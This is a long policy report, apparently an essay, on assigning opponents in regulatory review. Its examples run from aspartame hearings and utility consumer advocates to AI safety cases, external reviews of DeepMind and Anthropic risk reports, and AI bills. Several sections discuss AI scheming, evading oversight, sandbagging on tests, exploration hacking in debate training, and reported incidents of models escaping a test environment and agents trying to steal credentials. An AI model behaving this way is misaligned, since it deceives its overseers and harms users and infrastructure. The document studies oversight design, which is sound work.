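After three days of testimony, the board agreed with Searle that aspartame would not cause brain damage. This was fairly easy to judge because an adult would have to take about 600 sweetener tablets at one sitting to reach even the cautious limit set for pregnant women.

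The board agreed with Olney about tumours. It relied partly on a two-year study in which, by the time of the hearing, pathologists had also diagnosed one tumour in the rats that ate no aspartame:

| Dose of aspartame | Rats with brain tumours | After the board combined the groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest | 4 | 5 (3.1%) |
| Second lowest | 1 | (included above) |
| Second highest | 5 | 7 (4.3%) |
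| Highest | 2 | (included above) |

The results rose steadily with the dose only when the groups were combined in pairs. The board thought this might mean that aspartame caused tumours, and in October 1980 it revoked the approval until Searle had done more research.

In July 1981 the board was overruled by a new Commissioner, who thought the apparent rise depended largely on one unusual tumour in the highest-dose group. The rat with this tumour had eaten aspartame for only eight weeks, and the food safety bureau argued the tumour must have started before birth. Without it, one combined group would have had five tumours and the other six.

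The two sides also disagreed about how often such rats develop brain tumours when untreated. The board relied on published studies that put the rate below 1%, which made the tumours in Searle's rats look suspicious. The Commissioner preferred figures from the National Cancer Institute, which had found tumours in 2.2% of untreated rats of the same strain, from the same supplier. That was close to the rate of about 2% in Searle's own untreated rats.

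GAO reports that three of the five advisers who reviewed the tumour question for the Commissioner did not think Searle's studies had ruled out a risk. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo, according to UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987). The Commissioner also cited a new Japanese study in support of his final decision. It had arrived after the board's decision, so the participants in the hearing had not had a chance to criticise it.

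The board also limited what it would consider. The objectors showed it a photograph of animal feed containing large lumps of a substance that forms when aspartame breaks down, and argued that the rats in one study might have eaten around the lumps. The board refused to examine how well Searle had carried out its studies, because it understood its job as interpreting the data and the auditors had already checked the data's quality. GAO thought this was within the board's authority, but an opponent who may dispute only what the data mean cannot expose a badly run test.

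The objectors changed the board's decision but not the final one. This doesn't show which decision was right, and GAO did not try to judge whether aspartame was safe. The board found only that Searle had not ruled out that aspartame caused tumours. Mazur's trials had also ended with questions that nobody could answer, and the process stopped there. In the aspartame case, the board could still reach a decision because Searle had the burden of proof, although the Commissioner then disagreed that the question was open.

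The hearing took three days, but the Commissioner's decision came about a year and a half later. Most of the delay before the hearing came from the audit, which the FDA would have needed anyway once it doubted Searle's research.

In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) compares this case with three other US reviews and concludes that negotiation works better than adversarial fact-finding. In one of them, an expert panel reviewed sulfites, preservatives that can cause severe allergic reactions. The panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists, it recommended banning some uses instead, and the FDA's partial ban met no serious opposition.

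The aspartame board's decision revoked the approval, and the Commissioner had to overrule it and publish detailed reasons, though Jasanoff describes the board's findings as merely advisory. She bases her broader argument on four cases, which she judges largely by whether people accepted the result. That is a sensible test for an agency that needs public trust, but people can accept a wrong decision, and negotiators may agree on one.

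### Consumer advocates in utility cases

The best evidence that an assigned opponent changes decisions comes from the regulation of electricity prices. In most US states, a public commission sets the rates that a private electricity company may charge. The company presents its costs and asks for an increase. Customers together may lose a great deal, but each has too little at stake to hire lawyers and economists to oppose the increase.

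Many states therefore created a consumer advocate in the 1970s and 1980s, after a sharp rise in energy prices. Katz and Schneider (2020), in *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate*, report that more than 40 states have such an office. Most offices are separate from the commission and can appeal its decisions in court. Katz and Schneider, who each used to run one, describe small staffs facing companies that can afford teams of experts and give out information sparingly. They also say that most advocates have had political trouble at some point, despite their formal independence.

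Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied all 1,349 major rate reviews of US electricity companies between 1980 and 2007. They compared states with and without a consumer advocate, and used changes over time to separate the advocate's effect from other differences between states. For example, a state whose politicians already favoured consumers might be more likely both to create an advocate and to keep rates down.

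They looked mainly at the allowed return on equity, the rate of profit that a company may earn on its shareholders' investment. Commissions in states with an advocate set it 0.45 percentage points lower on average. On $1 billion of shareholders' money, that is $4.5 million a year. Fremeth and colleagues estimate that the lower rate reduced the average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to businesses.

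Companies asked for fewer rate reviews in states with an advocate. They may have postponed requests they expected an advocate to attack, or controlled their costs more tightly so they needed fewer increases. If so, an opponent can have an effect without appearing at a hearing, and a study of hearings alone would not detect that effect.

In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois regulators for a return of 11.0%. The state's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's own staff, a neutral party, recommended 10.19%. The commission commented on the value of the advocate's approach and settled on 10.045%. The advocate's evidence seems to have lowered the return further than the staff's review alone would have.

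Fremeth and colleagues attribute part of this influence to the rules. An advocate has a right to see everything the company files. A commission must also base its decision on the evidence and explain why it prefers one position to another, or a court may overturn the decision. The commission can still reject an advocate's argument, but it has to give reasons for doing so.

The average office had a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and a staff of 10 to 15. That budget is small compared with the estimated effect on even one company's income, but the effect is largely a transfer from the company to its customers, not a net gain to society. The study also does not show that the lower returns were more accurate. If a commission had been setting returns about right, an advocate could have pushed them too low, which might discourage investment.

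### The European Commission's merger panels

The European Commission both investigates large mergers and decides whether to allow them. Within a few months in 2002, a European court annulled three of its decisions to prohibit mergers. *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, says the judgments described a badly organised process in which officials had not compiled the evidence carefully.

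The Commission responded by creating panels later known as devil's advocate panels. The Lawyer's *Marriage vows* reported at the time that experienced officials from outside the case team would review the team's work in every in-depth merger investigation. The Commission also appointed a chief economist with a staff of about ten.

A panel's great advantage over an outside critic is that its members can read the confidential file. Running one mostly takes officials' time. But the members work for the institution whose case they are testing, and the Commission does not publish their reports, so outsiders cannot count how often a panel changed a case team's mind. WilmerHale doubted from the start that more layers of review would help, and warned of bureaucracy and power struggles.

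The Commission lost again in court even with the panels in place. In 2004 it cleared a merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, after first objecting to it. A group of independent record companies challenged the clearance, and in 2006 the court annulled it. Brandenburger and Janssens (2007), in *The Impala Judgment*, note that this was the first annulment of an unconditional clearance, and that the Commission had to investigate again more than two years after the deal closed. The Commission cleared the merger again, and in 2008 the EU's highest court set aside the 2006 judgment.

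One contested case cannot show whether the panels worked. They might have prevented other mistakes, and any improvement would be hard to attribute because the chief economist was appointed at about the same time. But outsiders who could go to court did force the Commission to reconsider, both before and after the panels were created.

### Surveillance applications and nuclear licences

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only from the government, because the people the government wants to monitor cannot know about the application. Since 2015 the law has required the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge decides that this is not appropriate. The adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain technical matters. Advisers cannot appeal, but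 the court can refer a legal question to a higher court.

In 2015 an adviser argued that the FBI's searches of collected communications for information about Americans were unconstitutional, but the court disagreed. In 2018 advisers objected to the rules for these searches, and the court found the rules inadequate. A higher court upheld part of that ruling in 2019, and the FBI changed the rules. The judge might have reached the same conclusion without the advisers, but the case shows that an opponent can test secret evidence without making it public.

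Nuclear licensing in the United States relies on volunteers to oppose applications. People whom a licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a hearing, but they must identify a specific fault in the application and support their claim with facts or expert opinion. They also pay for their own lawyers and experts. The board that hears the case normally has three members, who combine legal and technical expertise. In the more common type of hearing, the board questions the witnesses and the parties only suggest questions, so the procedure is partly inquisitorial.

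Opponents have occasionally won. In 1997 a board ruled against a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana after a local group challenged how the company had chosen the site and how the plant would affect nearby Black communities. The commissioners reversed part of the ruling in 1998, and the company withdrew its application. One such case does not show how often hearings improve licences, and groups without money or expert help may never get a hearing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations and streamline its public hearings, so the procedure described here predates that overhaul.

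### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use mathematical models to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance telling banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who are objective enough to find the faults and influential enough to get them corrected. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The guidance does not require a hearing or an opposing case. The bank pays the reviewers, and government examiners check whether the process works.

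JPMorgan Chase had such reviewers, and in January 2012 they approved a new model for a trading portfolio that later lost about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found that their review was inadequate and that they had been under some pressure to finish it quickly. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The reviewers had access to the model, and the error was simple once someone looked for it, but they apparently lacked the time or the independence to insist on a proper check.

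This is a single failure, and successful challenges inside banks rarely become public. But it shows why a regulator cannot assume an opponent is effective just because an organisation chart includes one.

### When opponents change decisions

Opponents had the clearest influence where they could see the applicant's evidence and the decision-maker had to answer them. Consumer advocates have both advantages, and so did Olney. But a right to an answer does not guarantee success, and in the aspartame case the Commissioner gave detailed reasons for rejecting the objection. The Commission's merger panels have the same access to evidence, but outsiders cannot see whether officials answered the panels' criticisms.

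An opponent's independence also matters, though it takes different forms. Consumer advocates have their own budgets and can go to court. The surveillance court's advisers cannot appeal, yet they may have helped change the FBI's rules, perhaps because they argue before a judge who does not work for the agency seeking permission. JPMorgan's reviewers, by contrast, worked for the same bank as the traders who wanted the model approved.

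It also helps if the applicant cannot avoid the contest. The science court needed both sides to volunteer, and the winning side had little reason to. Searle and the electricity companies could not get official permission without facing their opponents.

These comparisons suggest which powers an opponent needs, but cannot show how much each contributes. Only Fremeth and colleagues compared a large number of decisions made with and without an opponent, and the advocates they studied had access to evidence, public funding and a right of appeal all at once.

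## Safety cases, risk cases and outside review of AI systems

In a rate case, a consumer advocate argues against a specific document, the electricity company's filing. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, a regulator may have to approve a safety case before granting a licence. Some AI developers now publish such arguments, and a few outsiders have reviewed them.

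### From a claim to its evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system and how people will use it. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence supports those claims. A list of test results is not a safety case, because the reader still has to work out why the results mean the system is safe.

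Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument, which they compare to reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The AI system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system might be capable of causing a catastrophe, but the developer's safeguards prevent it.
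- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** the head of the security firm says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move down the list as their systems became more capable.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model to the public for a year and has to rule out that an unskilled user could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The table shows part of an invented safety case, with replies a critic might make.

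| Claim | Evidence | Critic's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a hospital's network | It failed 40 practice break-ins | Attackers will connect it to better software than the testers did |
| The tests measured its full ability | Extra training on break-ins did not improve its results | It may have recognised the tests and failed on purpose |
| It will stay this weak for a year | The developer allowed for a year of better tools | Tools improved by more than that last year |
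| Nobody can steal the model and retrain it | A security firm tested the servers | The firm did not test staff accounts |

The developer can also attach probabilities to the claims. Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 0.1% and the developer estimates a 0.04% risk from each of three routes to catastrophe. The total could be as high as 0.12%, so the case fails even though each risk is below the limit. But the total omits any route the developer didn't think of, however dangerous.

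### Putting AI systems "on trial"

Clymer and colleagues propose risk cases mainly because safety arguments can leave out important dangers. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that this happens often and that evaluators may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a British military aircraft, and proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on what could go wrong.

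Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read both the safety case and the risk case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". Outside experts would write the risk case. Ideally, the two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person, as at the FDA's advisory committees. The evaluators would then decide. Regulators could fund these experts so that at least as much expert effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

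Critics appointed to oppose every system would always object, so the evaluators would have to judge each risk case on its content. The critics would probably help most by pointing to something the evaluators could check, such as the untested staff accounts in the example.

Buhl and colleagues therefore rely heavily on the reviewer. The ideal reviewing body would understand advanced AI and risk assessment, have time to study each case in depth, and have access to the model and the power to demand information. Few bodies meet all these criteria. Within a company, an ethics board may be more independent than the safety team but have less time and less practical experience with the models. A government regulator may need to pay unusually high salaries to attract experts.

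Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by repeating a test, advising on one question or reviewing the whole case. Buhl and colleagues also mention the risk case as a way to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They think regulators can start using safety cases without waiting for outside reviewers, but they warn against relying heavily on safety cases until reviewers are capable. There is little direct evidence that safety cases make products safer in any industry, although most people who work with them consider them effective.

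### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is the fullest published attempt to find flaws in an AI developer's safety case. It examines Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

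The argument had two parts. The first was that a scheming model would need both situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the setting it is in, and stealth, DeepMind's term for the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each read the argument alone and listed doubts. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm, and looked for facts that would undermine each claim. They also wrote three "counter-cases", similar to the risk cases Clymer and colleagues had proposed.

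Several basic points were unclear to them:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it only as research;
- how much damage counted as "severe harm";
- whether the case covered only the model or also the tools and memory that users might give it;
- whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees;
- what would show that the case had expired, given that developers were working to improve some of the abilities it said were missing.

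The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which was a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers also found counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody at either company had to hide anything, because one faulty change got past ordinary checks. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

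The reviewers judged that the test results supported less than DeepMind had claimed. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, and two others were weak evidence against the claim, including one in which models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. The situational awareness tests could not distinguish a model that did not understand its situation from one that understood it and chose not to act. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

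One counter-case developed this criticism. In other industries, engineers may have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion. Tests of behaviour alone cannot show this, since even under ideal conditions it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident. Another counter-case was that DeepMind relied on human oversight without describing it, although people tire, trust machines too easily and cannot read everything an AI system writes. The last was that testing a model provides little evidence about whether the company will control later changes to it or resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.

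Many of these criticisms are about missing information, and the reviewers did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also applied the standards for a release decision to what may have been a research paper. The CrowdStrike example is harder to dismiss because it casts doubt on a step in the argument itself.

DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers. It clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not see any list of hazards, description of the complete system or account of how staff supervised it, if these existed, and they spent much of their time reconstructing such material. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

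Their recommendations for future reviews include the following:

- Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's own analysis, first alone and then as a group.
- They should set out to show that the system is unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias.
- The developer should identify the weakest parts of its case and say what evidence would overturn it.
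- Trusted reviewers should see confidential material and, where possible, run tests and read the system's logs.
- The two sides should exchange several rounds of challenges and answers.
- The company should sign the safety case, rather than named employees, to make criticism easier to give and accept.

The reviewers noticed many of the main problems on their first reading, before the structured analysis, and those with more relevant experience noticed more. A regulator short of time might therefore learn a lot from several experts who each read a case independently for a few days. However, the reviewers were judging the value of their own work and did not compare their method with a simpler one.

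### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much more access in its reviews of the AI company Anthropic. Despite their name, Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases because they argue that the risk from its models is low.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not made the models' written reasoning look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first replied that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

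No reader of the public report could have known to ask for those details. The exchange resembles the experiment from 2000 in which questioning by a referee worked better than a contest when one side held private information. But METR could not verify everything it heard, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the written answers. Over the whole review, METR's list of problems shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, mostly because Anthropic changed its report or supplied more information.

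In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR's main objections to the evidence were that the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them, and that Anthropic had done little to establish the limits of what the model could do. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

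METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from the same spring, was more critical. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 49%.

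Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed, based on its own tests and the model's months of public use, that the risk was very low. The survey's flaws came to light partly because METR could read the questions.

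METR acted as an auditor when it checked Anthropic's evidence and as an adviser when it suggested improvements. It criticised the argument but was not asked to make the strongest case that the models were unsafe. Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews, though it did not do so. Anthropic had the same right over a shorter review that October by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on the company's internal report.

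Anthropic began to widen METR's access that month. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The public still could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

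In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

| Reviewer | Access | Role | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, on DeepMind | Public documents and brief contact | Opponent | Too late to affect the model's release |
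| METR, on Anthropic, 2025 to spring 2026 | Confidential drafts and answers to questions | Auditor and adviser | Anthropic revised its reports on models already in use |
| METR, on Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Auditor | Public disagreement about a warning threshold |

None of these reviewers could stop a release. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not independent enough to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which a ban on owning shares does not address. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The trust had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats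 with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR also made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This is closer to inquisitorial procedure, because the investigator starts with its own question instead of the developer's argument. The assessment still depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

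### A safety case that relies on AI debate

A developer could also use AI debate as part of its argument that a system is safe. In 2025, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched a safety case for a system trained by debate. The system would do AI research for its developer in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on a problem that would take people one or two weeks, then send back a paper. Staff would then reset the data centre.

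The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases, ε.
3. The error rate stays below ε after deployment, because the developer keeps training the system on debates about its work.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

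Suppose ε is 1%, the system takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotaging the research would take 50 coordinated bad actions. In one run, the system would take only about 10 bad actions, too few to succeed. But over six runs it could take about 60, so the argument fails if the system can coordinate its actions across runs. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this coordination.

The sketch depends on several conditions, two of which concern training. The debaters must not engage in exploration hacking, which means holding back winning arguments that they do not want training to reinforce. One possible check is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she is less likely to have been holding back. The debate must also defeat obfuscated arguments. UK AISI relied on the prover-estimator method for this, including its requirement that arguments be stable.

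Human judgments must also be good enough, with few systematic errors. A dishonest debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice. The prover-estimator method does not prevent this.

Finally, the stakes must be low enough that a few mistakes do little damage. That may be a reasonable assumption for a research system in an isolated data centre, but not for one that controls a power grid, where a single bad action could be disastrous. UK AISI did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case this way, partly because nobody knew how to rule out exploration hacking. The later DeepMind experiments with a critic in mathematics training give the second claim only limited support.

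### Debate in training and contests about a system

The UK AISI proposal and the risk case, which people often confuse, both involve opposing arguments. The proposal uses them in debate training, which is meant to improve a model, while the risk case uses them to test a developer's claim that its system is safe.

| | Debate in training | Contest about a system |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Is this research result correct? | Is this system safe enough to release? |
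| Opponents | Two copies of the model | The developer and a critic |
| Judge | Usually a model trained to predict human verdicts | A regulator or panel |
| Effect of the verdict | Changes the model | Decides what the developer may do |
| Typical failure | The model learns to exploit the judge | The developer withholds evidence |

Training a model by debate is meant to make the model more honest, while a hearing lets an opponent test the developer's safety claims. Neither substitutes for the other, so a regulator that required only "debate" could get the one it did not want.

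If a developer argued that debate training had made its system honest, someone writing a risk case could attack each of UK AISI's four claims, for example by looking for signs that the debaters had held back. AI systems could help people write both the safety case and the risk case, although a copy of the system under review might share the blind spots the critic was looking for.

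## How a law could require an opponent in AI oversight

None of the main AI laws and bills in the European Union and the United States requires anyone to argue against a developer's claim that its system is safe, though several require someone to check parts of that claim. Two American proposals would let the government and a developer argue against each other, but only once the government wanted to stop a model.

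### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Neither has to argue against the match, though, and both may make the same mistake. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as lifts.

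The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act treats a model as a component and a system as a particular set-up that uses the model. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code normally have to let qualified independent evaluators test these models, as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The code doesn't require the evaluators to make a case against the model.

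The EU's scientific panel of independent experts comes closer to an official critic. Under Article 90, it can send the European Commission a reasoned alert that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, have the model tested and, if necessary, restrict it or take it off the market. But the panel doesn't have to examine each release, and it can get a developer's documents only by asking the Commission to request them.

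Regulators could use incident reports to decide where to look, but LawAI found that the duty to report is unclear. Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems and never adapted it to models. Its reference to property seems to mean physical objects, which would leave out many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the Commission but did not report an incident in May, in which its agents flooded a registry of software packages and some tried to steal users' credentials.

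### Two American proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to hire an outside evaluator licensed by the government. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any faults, and the evaluator would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.

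This exchange resembles one round of a debate, but the evaluator is an auditor rather than an opponent. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less computing. LawAI recommends that California, which uses the same threshold, require developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

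The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The developer could demand a hearing on such an order, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would have to persuade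 a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent before it could block a model.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

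| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Certify themselves |
| Who hires them | The developer | The developer |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Who has the burden of proof | Commerce | Commerce |
| Role of the courts | Overturn unreasonable or unlawful orders | Decide the whole question afresh |

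Hashim considers the Anthropic draft much weaker overall, but better on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Anthropic's draft is closer to a trial, because a neutral judge would decide between the government and the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether the evidence supported it, although another officer could conduct the hearing. Both procedures protect developers from wrongful blocks, but if Commerce chose to leave a dangerous model on the market, neither would give anyone else the job of arguing against it.

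State law doesn't fill this gap. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes independent audits as the main distinguishing feature of SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026. But an audit is not an opposing case, and both federal proposals would override state rules on outside audits.

The federal rules could still change considerably. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation at the end of November and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

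### What an opponent would have to add

Suppose a regulator's panel reviews 100 systems, of which 10 are unsafe. Working alone, the panel blocks half of the unsafe systems and 5% of the safe ones. The regulator considers two possible opponents, either of whom would get the panel to block 80% of the unsafe systems. One would make the panel better at telling unsafe systems from safe ones, while the other would only make it stricter.

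| | Unsafe systems blocked (of 10) | Safe systems blocked (of 90) | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 5 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Opponent improves discrimination | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Opponent makes the panel stricter | 8 | 18.9 | 30% |

The figures are invented, but in a standard model a stricter panel also blocks more safe systems. Suppose the panel gives each system a danger score and blocks every system above a cut-off. Safe systems' scores follow a bell curve, and unsafe systems' scores follow an identical curve centred 1.64 standard deviations higher. A cut-off at the middle of the higher curve blocks 50% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. To block 80% of unsafe systems without judging the evidence any better, the panel has to lower the cut-off by 0.84 standard deviations, which raises the share of safe systems it blocks to 21%.

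The second opponent catches three more unsafe systems than the panel alone, but also blocks about 14 more safe ones. Adding it is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe system is more than about 4.8 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one system in 100 were unsafe, the threshold would be about 53 times.

A missed catastrophe could easily be that harmful, but the panel does not need an opponent to become stricter. It may also be hard to tell which kind of opponent a regulator has, because nobody may ever learn whether a blocked system was safe. A regulator could test this by running trial reviews of sound safety cases and cases with planted flaws, then comparing panels that heard an opponent with panels that did not.

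### Who opposes and who pays

Having the developer hire its own critic is the easiest arrangement to set up, and it needs little public money. The developer has some reason to choose people who understand its systems, but it may also choose people who are easy to satisfy. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

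Licensing could prevent the worst of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That gives evaluators a reason to find faults, but the penalty may come years later, or never, while the developer can choose another evaluator much sooner.

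A permanent public office, like the consumer advocates in electricity cases, would not depend on the developer for work. It could build expertise and compare one company's claims with another's. The government could fund it with a fee on large developers instead of taxes. However, it would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a government that disliked its objections could cut its budget or replace its head. It might also exaggerate small faults to show that it was needed.

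The regulator could instead choose a different critic for each case and pay it from the same fee. Different critics would be less likely to share blind spots, and none would depend on one company. But each would have to learn the system from the beginning, and critics who hoped to work for the developer later might be too lenient. A small permanent office that hired outside specialists for each case would avoid some of these problems, though it would cost more than either arrangement.

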